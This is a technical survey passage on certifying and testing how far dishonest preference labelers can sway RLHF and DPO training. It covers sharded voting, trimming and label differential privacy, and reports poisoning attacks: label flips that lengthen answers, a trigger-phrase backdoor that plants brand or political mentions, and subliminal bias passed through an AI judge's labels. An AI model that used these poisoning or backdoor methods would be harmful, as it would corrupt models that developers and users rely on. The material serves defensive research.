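The certificate also assumes that no labeler affects another shard indirectly. If the trainer picks the learning rate by checking it against everyone's labels, one labeler can influence all 20 models. Collecting labels in rounds causes the same problem, because early verdicts change the model that writes the responses everyone compares later. To avoid this, each shard would need its own model and responses throughout. Bose and colleagues (2025) study certificates against attackers who adapt during online learning, with applications to RLHF. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) note in *Towards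 Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that Bose and colleagues do not certify generated text.

### Random samples instead of shards

A trainer can also train each model on a random sample of the labels and let the models vote. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, develop certificates for combinations of sampling, label noise and input noise. An f-divergence, such as KL divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Their method bounds the divergence an attack can create between the randomized training sets, then checks whether any shift of that size could overturn the vote. The attacks it covers include changes to labels.

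Sampling individual labels protects poorly against a prolific labeler. Suppose one person gave 2.5% of the labels and each model trains on b labels drawn at random with replacement. A sample contains none of this person's labels with probability 0.975^b. The labeler can control any model whose sample contains their labels, so even a unanimous vote is safe from them only if more than half of the samples contain none. This limits b to 27, which is far too few labels to train a policy.

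As with shards, the remedy is to treat each labeler as the unit. With 40 labelers who each gave 800 labels, the trainer can draw up to 27 labelers with replacement for each model. The arithmetic is the same, but each draw can add as many as 800 labels instead of one. With 1,800 labelers, the limit rises to 1,247 draws.

Rose and Oprea also tested whether flipping labels at random strengthens the certificate. In image classification, they kept 90% of labels and redrew the rest at random, which gave stronger certificates than sampling alone only when there were two classes. When the task was to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, adding noise to both images and labels gave certificates that covered changes to as much as 3.5% of the training set. Preference labels also have two values, so the benefit may carry over to them, but none of these experiments involved training a language model.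 The method required 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence because the method estimates the vote from a sample of models.

### Certificates for generated text

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token may therefore not hold if an attacker can change the third. To account for this, Ghitu and Wicker have the shard models vote on each token and add the winner to the text before the next vote. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

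They distinguish the guarantee of stability, which means that the token cannot change at all, from that of validity, which means that an attacker cannot force one particular unwanted token. Two changed votes cannot alter the result of the 13–7 vote, so the output is stable against two changes. If no model voted for the unwanted token, it has to overtake both of the others to win. Six changed votes give it six, while the other 14 are split between two tokens, one of which must have at least seven. The output is therefore valid against six changes.

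Ghitu and Wicker applied this to DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between helpful and harmless answers. They divided it into 20 shards and trained three small models, OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, with β = 0.1. The table gives the average number of tokens covered, as a range over the three models. In the run-off version, the models vote again between the two leading tokens. To test validity, the researchers gave the models the opening words of an unsafe answer from the dataset and checked how far the models could be forced to continue it.

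| Changed examples | Stability, plain vote | Stability, with run-off | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 8.0–8.3 tokens | 20.5–25.4 tokens |
| 3 | 2.6–3.5 | 5.9–7.7 | 19.1–23.9 |
| 5 | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 | 18.5–21.8 |
| 7 | 0.6–1.2 | 1.7–2.7 | 13.1–14.7 |
| 9 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 | 8.2–9.2 |

A guarantee against one changed example thus covers about eight tokens, less than a typical sentence. The validity figures are higher but cover only one exact wording, so an attacker could still get the same unsafe advice worded differently.

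The budget counts changed examples. If the trainer put all of each labeler's examples in one shard, the same votes would give the same guarantees, counted in labelers instead of examples. The votes might be closer, though, because each model would learn the preferences of fewer people.

Ghitu and Wicker also calculate a collective certificate, which limits how many of 100 prompts an attacker can affect at once. It raised the validity figure for nine changes from 8–9 tokens to 21–23, because the attacker must spread the same nine changes over all the prompts. A labeler targeting one company doesn't need to do that, so the weaker single-prompt certificate is the relevant one.

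A large certificate can also be a sign of a bland model. A model that always gives the same answer, for example, has an unlimited certificate. Ghitu and Wicker found that phrases later in a response were often more stable than earlier ones because the models fell back on stock refusals. They think the small amount of data in each shard made these refusals more common.

### Attacks beyond the certified budget

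Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack in which they rewrote the preferred response in about 10% of the pairs to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, with the phrase "What do you think?" as the trigger. They measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the target after the trigger than a model trained on clean data did. For models trained on all the data, the increase was 3.3 to 48.9 percentage points at a sampling temperature of 0.8. When 20 models voted, it was 0 to 5.7 points.

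The certificate cannot explain this improvement. The attack changed far more than nine examples, and it altered the text of responses, which an ordinary labeler cannot do. Each shard model also trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it had less opportunity to learn the trigger and less to learn from the honest labels. The experiment did not compare answer quality.

### The cost of keeping every model

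Training 20 models, each on one of 20 equal shards of the data, doesn't have to take more computation than training one model on all of it. But using the policy takes 20 times as much computation for each answer, because every model has to process every token.

The added computation is clearer in a second experiment by Ghitu and Wicker, in which 500 copies of a small model voted on which software tool to call. A query took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran the copies in turn. Running them in parallel can remove the delay but not the extra computation. Half the test queries had certificates covering 249 or more changed examples, close to the maximum for 500 shards. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before training. Adjusting only the last three layers of each copy made the vote about six times faster, because the copies could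 share the earlier layers, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changed examples.

Choosing a tool is an easier case than writing an answer because there are few options and usually one is correct. For free text, voting on five tokens at a time cuts the work of checking validity to a fifth, but models that agree in substance may split their votes between slightly different phrases.

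A developer might want to train a single model to imitate the vote and discard the other 20. That model keeps the guarantee only if its training is deterministic and the certificates cover the full length of every response it learns from. Certificates that cover about eight tokens would be too short for most responses.

### Removing the most influential pairs

Another approach keeps a single model and limits which labels can affect it. Yang and colleagues score each pair by how much reversing its label would shift the gradient. In a log-linear policy, this score is β times the length of the feature difference between the two responses. The trainer can compute it without knowing whether the label is honest. The Trim-K method removes the K highest-scoring pairs before training. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives the highest-scoring ones the least weight.

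Let N be the number of pairs and δ the highest score that remains after trimming. If an attacker flips at most K labels, the gradient on the trimmed data differs from the gradient on the full, honest data by at most

(K · δ + sum of the K highest scores)/N + K · δ/(N − K)

The first fraction bounds the information lost by trimming. The second bounds the effect of flipped labels among the remaining pairs.

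If a labeler gave 5% of the labels and every pair has the maximum score of 2β, the first fraction is 0.2β and the second is about 0.105β, for a total of about 0.3β. At the start of training, the gradient on honest labels has length at most β, so the permitted error is at least 30% of that length.

Without trimming, the same labeler could shift the gradient by at most 0.1β. The formula can never give a smaller number than the limit for ordinary DPO, because it contains that limit, which is the sum of the K highest scores divided by N.

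Trimming looks better as an influence cap, which compares honest and dishonest labels under the same training method, so only the second fraction matters. For a 5% labeler, trimming beats ordinary DPO if δ is below 95% of the average score of the removed pairs. Trimming therefore helps when a few pairs have much more influence than the others.

The bound on the policy is much weaker. Yang and colleagues divide the gradient error by μ, the minimum curvature of the training objective, to bound how far the weights can move. The KL divergence between the attacked and honest policies is at most half the square of that bound. With β = 1 and 384 features, as in their main experiment, μ cannot exceed 1/384 in the example above. The bound on weight movement is then at least 117, and the bound on the divergence is at least about 6,900 nats. The largest divergence they measured for any method, with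 30% of labels flipped, was about 1.1 nats.

The proof also requires a log-linear policy, training that stays within a limited distance of the reference model, and pairs varied enough to cover every direction in which the weights move. K must be at least the true number of dishonest labels. For a guarantee against any one labeler, the trainer would have to set K to the largest number of labels any labeler supplied.

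### How trimming performed

Yang and colleagues tested these rules on log-linear policies that used fixed text features, not on full language models. They measured each policy's divergence from one trained by ordinary DPO on honest labels. In their main experiment, they flipped 30% of the labels on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. When the flipped pairs were exactly those with the highest scores, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. But when the attacker chose flips to push the policy toward a specific target, trimming raised the divergence from 0.289 to 0.335. Trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs in that case, along with many honest labels.

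The same experiment tested the noise-corrected loss, rDPO, with the correct flip rate of 30%. It had the best result against random flips, reducing the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010, but it raised the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079 against the targeted attack. This supports the earlier argument that correcting for random errors amplifies deliberate ones.

They then ran the targeted attack on smaller samples from three datasets, each with 6,000 training pairs. The penalty in the table is the quadratic one that keeps the weights near the reference model. Lower numbers are better.

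| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | Penalty only | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
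| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 5%, a plausible share for one labeler, neither trimming nor the penalty brought the policy closer to the honest one. The penalty alone moved it further away than the attack did. Soft-Trim-K gave the only improvement at that level, from 0.015 to 0.014 on HH-RLHF. At 30%, nearly all the benefit came from the penalty.

The researchers also used held-out data to choose how many pairs to remove when 20% of labels were flipped. Without the penalty, the best choice for Trim-K in eight of nine runs was to remove no pairs.

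## Attack experiments: how far dishonest labels move a model in practice

A proof has to cover every possible attack, so its bound may greatly overstate what a real labeler can do. Attack experiments instead show what at least one attacker achieved. In experiments on language models, reversing 3% to 5% of the preference labels made answers noticeably longer. But the attackers could pick those labels from the whole dataset, which a single labeler usually cannot do.

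### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues calculate how few labels an annotator would have to reverse to make training produce a chosen reward function. They start with a reward model whose features are fixed. When training has minimized this model's loss, the sum of (σ(h) − t) · Δφ over all comparisons is zero, where t is 1 or 0 depending on the verdict and Δφ is the feature difference between the two responses. The labels affect this equation only through the sum of t · Δφ, a vector with one number per feature. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model, even if thousands of verdicts differ.

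An attacker can use this to avoid wasted flips. Suppose 100 comparisons have the same feature difference, and an attack reverses 30 votes in one direction and 10 in the other. Reversing 20 votes in the first direction would have the same effect with half as many flips. Such redundancy is common when there are many labels and few features. On synthetic data, attackers could save flips this way once there were about five labels per feature. Adding fixed features increases the number of flips an attack needs, because the attacker has to match more numbers.

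Kusaka and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of flips that each reward function requires. If an untrusted annotator labels k items, they cannot produce any reward function whose bound exceeds k, but the trainer has to treat all the others as possible. The set of possible reward functions can be much larger than it would be if the trainer assumed that the attacker wastes no flips. If the features also change during training, an attacker may in the worst case have to match only one number instead of d. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic, because training would have to settle on one particular set of features among many that fit equally well.

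An experiment on language models tested whether an attack could work with fewer flipped labels. It removed the redundant flips from an existing attack that reverses 5% of labels to make answers longer, then trained three models with DPO at β = 0.1.

| Dataset | Model | Labels reversed after the saving | Extra length, full 5% attack | Extra length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 4.3% | 44% | 40% |
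| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 4.5% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 4.6% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3.5% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | 3.5% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | 4.0% | 163% | 127% |

The reduction in flips was larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons versus 73,907 in the other dataset. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, there was no reduction because the models had more features than training labels. The reduced attack did not always match the original. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it used 30% fewer flips but lost half the effect. One reason is that the theory allows fractional changes to the probability of a verdict, whereas a real vote has to go one way or the other.

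### Longer answers and more harmful ones

The original attack comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They trained LLaMA-7B with a reward model and reinforcement learning, using the harmlessness labels in a set of 330,000 comparisons. The attacker could only reverse labels, and aimed to make the model's answers longer and so more expensive to produce. The table shows the results at a 5% poisoning rate.

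| Labels reversed | Average answer | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| Random choice among pairs where the shorter answer had won | 74 tokens | 57% | 13.7% |
| Chosen to lengthen answers but preserve safety | 86 tokens | 73% | 9.9% |
| Chosen only to lengthen answers | 116 tokens | 82% | 16.7% |

The attack failed at 1%, where the model gave longer answers to fewer than half of the prompts. It needed at least 3%. A version meant to affect only questions that begin with "How" was only partly selective. The model gave longer answers to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of the others.

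A later version of the study, *RLHFPoison* (2023), covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. The only defense it considers is a basic filter based on each example's loss. Kusaka and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of reward-model poisoning by Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied private RLHF). That study found that label flipping works against RLHF and that existing defenses provide limited protection.

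Attackers who can add their own comparisons are harder to stop. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that filters have difficulty detecting poisoned preferences added this way. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the effect of the poisoning.

### What one labeler could reach

In a pool of 25 equally active labelers, each supplies 4% of the labels, which is within the range of these attacks. But a labeler can reverse only their own verdicts. If an attack needs the 5,000 most useful labels out of 100,000, a labeler who judges a random 5% of the items will get only about 250 of them. Judge rotation therefore makes attacks that rely on carefully chosen labels much less realistic, though it helps less if labelers can pick their own items.

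The random flips in the second row of the table are closer to what a labeler could do under rotation, which is to always vote for the longer answer. This changes a label only when an honest labeler would have picked the shorter one. The clean reward model gave the shorter answer a higher score in about 58% of test pairs. If honest verdicts follow the same pattern, the labeler would have to supply about 8.5% of all labels to reverse 5% of them. That is a large share for one person in a big pool, but a small one for an AI judge. The random flips also nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, so a labeler who only wanted longer answers could make harmful ones more common without intending to.

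### Small sets of flips against DPO

Yang and colleagues tested much smaller attacks on log-linear policies. Because each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, an attacker must find flips whose vectors add up to the required total. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, but search methods could recover 7 flips among 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and 10 among 401 when the comparisons were not too similar. In the 50-comparison case, the attacked policy was about 19 times further from the clean policy than from the attacker's target.

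These budgets are 14% and 2.5% of the labels, and a single labeler could easily supply ten labels. However, the researchers built each target by flipping 7 or 10 labels, so a small set of flips that reached it was guaranteed to exist. The experiment shows that an attacker can find such a set when there is one. It does not show that ten flips are enough to reach any policy the attacker might want.

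Yang and colleagues also prove conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed. Let G be the length of the honest loss's gradient at the target policy, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from that policy. Each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so reaching the target exactly takes at least G/(2β) flips. A smaller β lowers the limit on how far each flip can shift the gradient.

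The limit is stricter if the flips push in different directions. When the vectors are at right angles, K flips can shift the gradient by at most √K times the largest single shift, which for 800 flips is about 28 times instead of 800. But the condition depends on the two most similar comparisons in the dataset, so a single pair of near duplicates rules out the stricter limit. A labeler who targets one topic will probably have many similar comparisons, whose shifts add up almost in full.

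### Is DPO easier to attack than RLHF?

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the two methods in theory. Their attacker invents new comparisons with any desired feature difference and adds them to N honest ones. For DPO with a log-linear policy, and ignoring a small tolerance, they prove that the attacker needs at least about

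(λ/0.28) · D² − N

invented comparisons. D is the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference model, and λ is the strength of the quadratic penalty for leaving the reference model. For RLHF, they prove an upper limit on the number needed, which depends on the size of the reward weights that would produce the target policy. From these two results, they conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model.

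This advantage may not exist for modest changes. With 32,000 honest comparisons and λ at 0.01 per comparison, the DPO bound is zero or negative for every target within a distance of about 5.3 from the reference weights. The attack also requires more control than a labeler has by voting alone. Nika and colleagues leave label flipping to future work, so their comparison does not show which method gives a dishonest labeler more influence.

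### Attacks on private learners

Neither Kusaka and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained the attacked models with label DP or label smoothing. The closest test is the targeted attack on log-linear policies described earlier, in which the noise-corrected loss more than tripled the divergence from the honest policy. Most evidence on attacks against private training comes from simpler models.

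*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* includes attacks on two private methods, objective perturbation and output perturbation. The first adds a random linear term to the training loss, and the second adds random noise to the trained weights. The attacker could change the features of training items and, in regression tasks, their labels as well.

In one test, the attacker tried to move a private classifier's weights to a chosen target, with 317 training points and ε = 0.1. The attacker's error was half the squared distance from the target. Changing ten points left an average error of 3.43, and changing all 317 reduced it to 1.20. The theorem would have allowed 317 changes to reduce the error by a factor of up to e^31.7, or nearly 60 trillion. According to the paper, the attack may be too weak, or the bound may be too loose because it ignores how the particular learner works.

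The bound is loose for some goals, such as moving the weights close to a specific target. With output perturbation, the training data determine only the center of the noisy weights' distribution. Even an attacker who controls every item cannot bring the average squared distance from the target below the variance of the noise. This may also explain why the attacks came closer to the bound as ε increased, since a larger ε means less noise. But an attacker who only needs the weights to land somewhere in a large region is not limited in the same way.

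The paper also gives evidence that attacks could improve. Of the four versions tested, the one that accounts for the noise and picks its items most carefully generally works best. A still better attack might close more of the gap, so a trainer can't treat the weakness of known attacks as a guarantee. On a set of 1,598 wines with ε = 1, changing 100 of them (6.3%) already reduced the attacker's cost substantially.

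### When privacy makes the outcome worse

*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) argues that differential privacy itself is not a defense against data poisoning. Oprea and Jagielski trained logistic regression to tell handwritten threes from fives. For each of 100 test images, they replaced five training examples with mislabeled copies of that image. One labeler could supply five labels but could not normally insert the copied images.

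The vulnerability score is 0 if a defense brings the loss back to that of an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it does no better than ordinary training on the poisoned data.

| Training method | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 1 |
| Private, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 |
| Private, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 |

These results are compatible with the theorem because the two use different baselines. The theorem compares a private model under attack with the same model without the attack. The vulnerability score compares it with an ordinary model that nobody attacked, so the score also includes the damage from the noise. Suppose an attack raises an ordinary model's loss on an image from 0.01 to 0.03 and a private model's loss from 0.60 to 0.62. The attack adds 0.02 to both losses, but the private model's vulnerability score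 is (0.62 − 0.01)/(0.03 − 0.01), or about 30.

Private training can limit the labeler's influence and still leave the developer with a worse model than the attack would have. Oprea and Jagielski found that the images most vulnerable to poisoning were also those that private models most often got wrong, with a correlation of −0.83 between poisoning damage and the private models' accuracy.

They then tested gradient clipping, the step in DP-SGD that limits the size of each example's gradient, without adding noise. At the best setting, the median vulnerability was 0.24, clipping did better than ordinary training in 60% of cases, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. They think clipping explains much of the protection that earlier work had credited to DP-SGD. However, clipping without noise provides no differential privacy, and they warn that attacks designed around it may do better.

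### Measuring influence with planted labels

Trainers can also attack their own training procedure to measure how much influence it allows. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used data poisoning to test whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its proof guarantees.

For preference labels, an audit could work as follows. The trainer runs training many times with honest labels and many times with k planted labels reversed, then counts how often some chosen outcome occurs. If its probability is p with the planted labels and q without them, label DP with δ = 0 requires p ≤ e^(kε) · q. Rearranging gives

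ε ≥ ln(p/q)/k

so the true ε cannot be smaller than the value on the right. Suppose one reversed label raises the frequency of an outcome from 100 to 300 in 1,000 runs. The ratio is 3, which suggests an ε of at least 1.1. After allowing for chance with 95% confidence, the lower limit is about 0.8. If a trainer had claimed ε = 0.5, this audit would show that the claim was wrong.

The trainer can measure a whole labeler's influence by inventing a labeler and planting all of that labeler's labels. The formula, with k = 1, then gives a lower bound on the per-labeler ε. The planted labels should follow a plan that a real attacker might use, such as always favoring one company.

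A low audit result does not prove that influence is small, because a different set of labels or outcome might reveal more. The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. Even if the outcome occurred in all 1,000 runs with the planted labels and in none without them, the lower bound on ε would be only about 5.6 at 95% confidence. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) compared two ways of designing planted examples for DP-SGD and found that they performed about equally well.

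Training a large language model thousands of times is impractical, but *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes newer audits that need only one or two runs. To audit label DP this way, a trainer could set 1,000 planted labels by coin flips, train once, and try to guess each label from the finished model. Label DP with δ = 0 limits the expected share of correct guesses to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. Guessing 80% correctly would suggest an ε of at least 1.4, before allowing for chance.

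The same survey reports that models with identical formal guarantees can leak very different amounts of information in practice, depending on training settings such as the learning rate or batch size. A real labeler may therefore have more influence over one policy than over another with the same proved ε.

### Traits that pass through a judge's choices

The attacks so far used labels that visibly favored the attacker's goal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference through choices that seem unrelated to it. A neutral model, the student, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was a second copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model, instructed to love a certain animal. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much more likely the judge was to write it with those instructions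 than without them. They labeled the highest-scoring continuation as better and the lowest-scoring one as worse.

After DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs, labeled by a judge that loved cats, the student's preference score for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. With every label reversed, the score was 7.9 points lower than the control's. Both versions used the same pairs of number sequences, so the labels alone caused the 13-point difference. The effect was weakest for pandas, and in some cases a second round of training strengthened it.

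The judge had more control here than an ordinary labeler because its scores determined which two of the five continuations formed a pair and which one won. It also supplied all the labels, although this is normal when a developer uses one AI judge. The researchers leave tests with different model families to future work. Earlier research on hidden signals found stronger effects when both models had the same architecture.

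Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with GRPO. The student wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The student's preference moved toward that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different animal. Unlike Magistrali and colleagues, Kim and Choi did not subtract a neutral judge's scores. In their design, doing so would remove the part of the effect that all the judges share, which was at least 96% of the total.

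Checking the text for signs of bias would not help here, because the text contains only numbers or nonsense. Label DP's guarantee would cover such hidden signals because it doesn't depend on what the labels mean. But if one judge supplies every label, a per-labeler ε of 1 with δ = 0 would let the labels convey at most about 1.4 bits to the policy, far too little for useful training. Rotating among judges could dilute a preference that only one of them has, but not an effect that they all share.

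## Training experiments: what each measure costs in alignment quality

Researchers have trained language models with label DP applied either to whole labelers or to single labels. Zhang and colleagues capped each labeler's total influence, and at their stricter setting the trained policy wrote worse summaries than the model they started from. Methods that cap only the influence of a single label gave results much closer to those of ordinary training, but they put practically no limit on someone who supplies many labels.

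### Capping whole labelers

The method of Zhang and colleagues, called AUP-RLHF, adds noise while training the reward model. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of labelers and average the gradient over each person's own labels, which gives one vector per labeler.
2. For each labeler, count how many vectors in the batch lie within a distance τ of theirs. If the average count, plus some random noise, is below 80% of the batch, stop training.
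3. Count again with a distance of 2τ. Drop every labeler who is close to less than half of the batch, keep everyone who is close to at least two-thirds of it, and decide the cases in between at random.
4. Average the remaining vectors, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and update the reward model.

Each batch in the experiments had 50 labelers, with ten labels drawn from each labeler. A labeler close to fewer than 25 of the 50 always drops out, and a labeler close to 30 of them has a 60% chance of staying.

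User-wise DP-SGD, the simpler alternative, is ordinary DP-SGD that treats each labeler's average gradient as one example. AUP-RLHF can add less noise because gradients averaged over many labels differ less from one another, so a small τ is enough. With 50 labels per labeler, AUP-RLHF's noise level was 0.46 at ε = 3, compared with 1.18 for user-wise DP-SGD, and 0.19 compared with 0.75 at ε = 8. At ε = 1 it had no advantage (2.43 compared with 2.40).

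The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. It had 1,800 labelers with 50 labels each, and ε applied to all of a labeler's labels together, with δ = 0.00001. The researchers trained only the last layer of a small reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B against it. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those it produced before preference training.

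At ε = 3, every private method won fewer than half of these comparisons on both models, so a developer would have gotten better summaries by skipping preference training. AUP-RLHF did best, but it won only 39% on Gemma. At ε = 8, its win rate on Gemma rose to 63%, so preference training did improve the summaries. But at ε = 8, one labeler can still multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 2,981.

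The cap may not require such a large loss in quality. The proved lower bound on the loss it causes is tiny for a pool of this size, so a better algorithm might lose much less. The small reward model may also have lowered quality. However, the paper's privacy theorem covers only ε below 1, and the researchers relied on accounting software to set the noise for the experiments.

### What outlier removal does to minority views

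Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory that all labelers share one reward function. Differences between labelers are then due to chance, and the labelers' average gradients move closer together as each person supplies more labels. Real disagreements don't shrink with more labels, so the filter can wrongly treat them as errors.

Suppose that 45 of the 50 labelers in a batch agree closely, while the other five share a different view that puts their gradients more than 2τ away. The average count in step 2 is 41, just above the required 40, so training continues. But each of the five is close to only five labelers, including themselves, so step 3 drops them all. If six labelers dissent instead, the average count falls to 39.4 and, ignoring the noise in the test, training stops. A distinct minority therefore either loses all influence or stops training, and a group of dishonest labelers could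 use the second outcome to sabotage a run.

User-wise DP-SGD treats minorities better in this respect. It shortens their gradients but leaves them in the average.

The filter is also poor at detecting targeted dishonesty. A labeler who votes honestly on most items but always favors one company may have an average gradient close to everyone else's. The added noise, rather than outlier removal, limits that labeler's influence.

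The TL;DR experiment probably provides little evidence about how the filter affects minority views. Real annotators rarely supply exactly 50 labels each, so each "labeler" was most likely a group of labels made by dividing up the dataset. If the division was random, no group represented a distinct view for the filter to remove.

### Flipping preference labels at scale

Label DP training developed in image classification. Ghazi and colleagues trained their models in stages. A model trained on the first batch of noisy labels guessed the likely classes for the next images, and the randomizer chose only among those. Malek and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, added Laplace noise to the labels and used Bayes' rule to estimate the true ones. They also tested having models trained on separate shards of the data vote on labels for a final model. Narrowing the choice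 helps most when there are many classes. With only two, the randomizer can either randomly flip the verdict as usual or ignore it and use the model's guess.

Jiang and colleagues developed PrivDPO for preference labels. Their ε covers one label. Let ψ be the model's current estimate of the chance that the losing response should have won. Ordinary DPO moves the model toward the winner with weight ψ. PrivDPO replaces this weight with

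- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

For example, if the model favors neither response, ψ is 0.5. At ε = 1, PrivDPO then pushes the model toward the winner with weight 1.08 73% of the time and toward the loser with the same weight the other 27%, so the average push toward the winner is still 0.5.

Each PrivDPO update is algebraically the same as applying randomized response to the label and then using the noise-corrected DPO loss, although Jiang and colleagues present the method as an alternative to flipping labels. Because the trainer adds the noise, a dishonest labeler can't gain extra influence by skipping the randomizer.

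The trainer multiplies each example's loss by a random number. This adds almost no training time, and the researchers used it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. DP-SGD, by contrast, has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every example, which made training a 3-billion-parameter model take six times as long. It also protects the prompt and responses, not only the label, so it adds noise that label DP doesn't need. Even at ε = 16, the resulting model ranked only 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO.

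PrivDPO also removes a second way for labels to influence the policy. Developers often prepare a model for DPO by training it to imitate the winning responses, which lets labelers influence the reference model before the private stage begins. Jiang and colleagues instead train it on both responses in each pair equally, so the reference model doesn't depend on which one the labeler preferred.

The next table shows accuracy on HH-RLHF, which is the share of test pairs in which training raised the log-probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected response. Guessing would give 50%. The columns for uncorrected flips show results for randomized response followed by ordinary DPO.

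| Model | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Uncorrected flips, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected flips, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO kept 92% of ordinary DPO's gain over guessing on Qwen and Llama, and 78% on Pythia. At ε = 0.5, it kept 55% to 69%. Most of these figures come from one training run each, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs.

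GPT-4.1 also compared answers from PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 with answers from ordinary DPO, for three models on each of three datasets. PrivDPO won 40.2% to 49.6% of the comparisons, with an average of 46.5%. This is a modest loss, given that the trainer in effect flips 38% of the labels.

The dataset's size helps explain why the loss is so small. By the n/c² rule, the roughly 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF are equivalent to about 9,700 ordinary ones at ε = 0.5. That may be enough to learn most of what the dataset can teach a model of this size. A developer who starts with 10,000 labels would have the equivalent of only 600 and could expect a larger loss. The Qwen and Llama models had also already been instruction-tuned, and the researchers cannot rule out that this tuning used some of the same public data.

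Jiang and colleagues also measured how much individual labels affected the models. They used each trained model to guess the verdicts in its training data, then calculated how much more the model improved guesses on training pairs than on new pairs. On HH-RLHF, the difference was 9.8 percentage points for ordinary DPO, which had memorized many individual verdicts, and 0.01 points for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, which had memorized almost none.

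That protection doesn't extend to someone who supplies many labels. At ε = 0.5, a person who gave 50 labels could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^25, or about 72 billion. To keep that factor to 20, as in AUP-RLHF's stricter setting, no one could supply more than six labels, and labeling all of HH-RLHF would take nearly 27,000 people. The guarantee also holds only for a single pass over the data, because PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses a label. Jiang and colleagues leave per-labeler protection to future work.

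### The cost of leaving flips uncorrected

Label smoothing has performed better in image classification than its bias might suggest. *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (Lukasik et al., 2020) reports that it could be competitive with loss correction when training labels were noisy.

In the PrivDPO experiments, correcting for label flips worked better than smoothing. Uncorrected flips act like smoothing on average, so the results without correction approximate smoothing with s = 0.27 and s = 0.38. Accuracy without correction was 0.8 to 3.3 points lower than with PrivDPO, which corrects for the same flips. When GPT-4.1 compared answers at ε = 0.5, PrivDPO won 55.5% to 78.9% of the time.

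These figures probably overstate how much smoothing lowers alignment quality. The uncorrected runs include random noise that smoothing alone would not add, and developers usually smooth much less, with s around 0.1. Conditions were also ideal for correction, because the trainer knew the exact flip rate and no attacker chose the flips.
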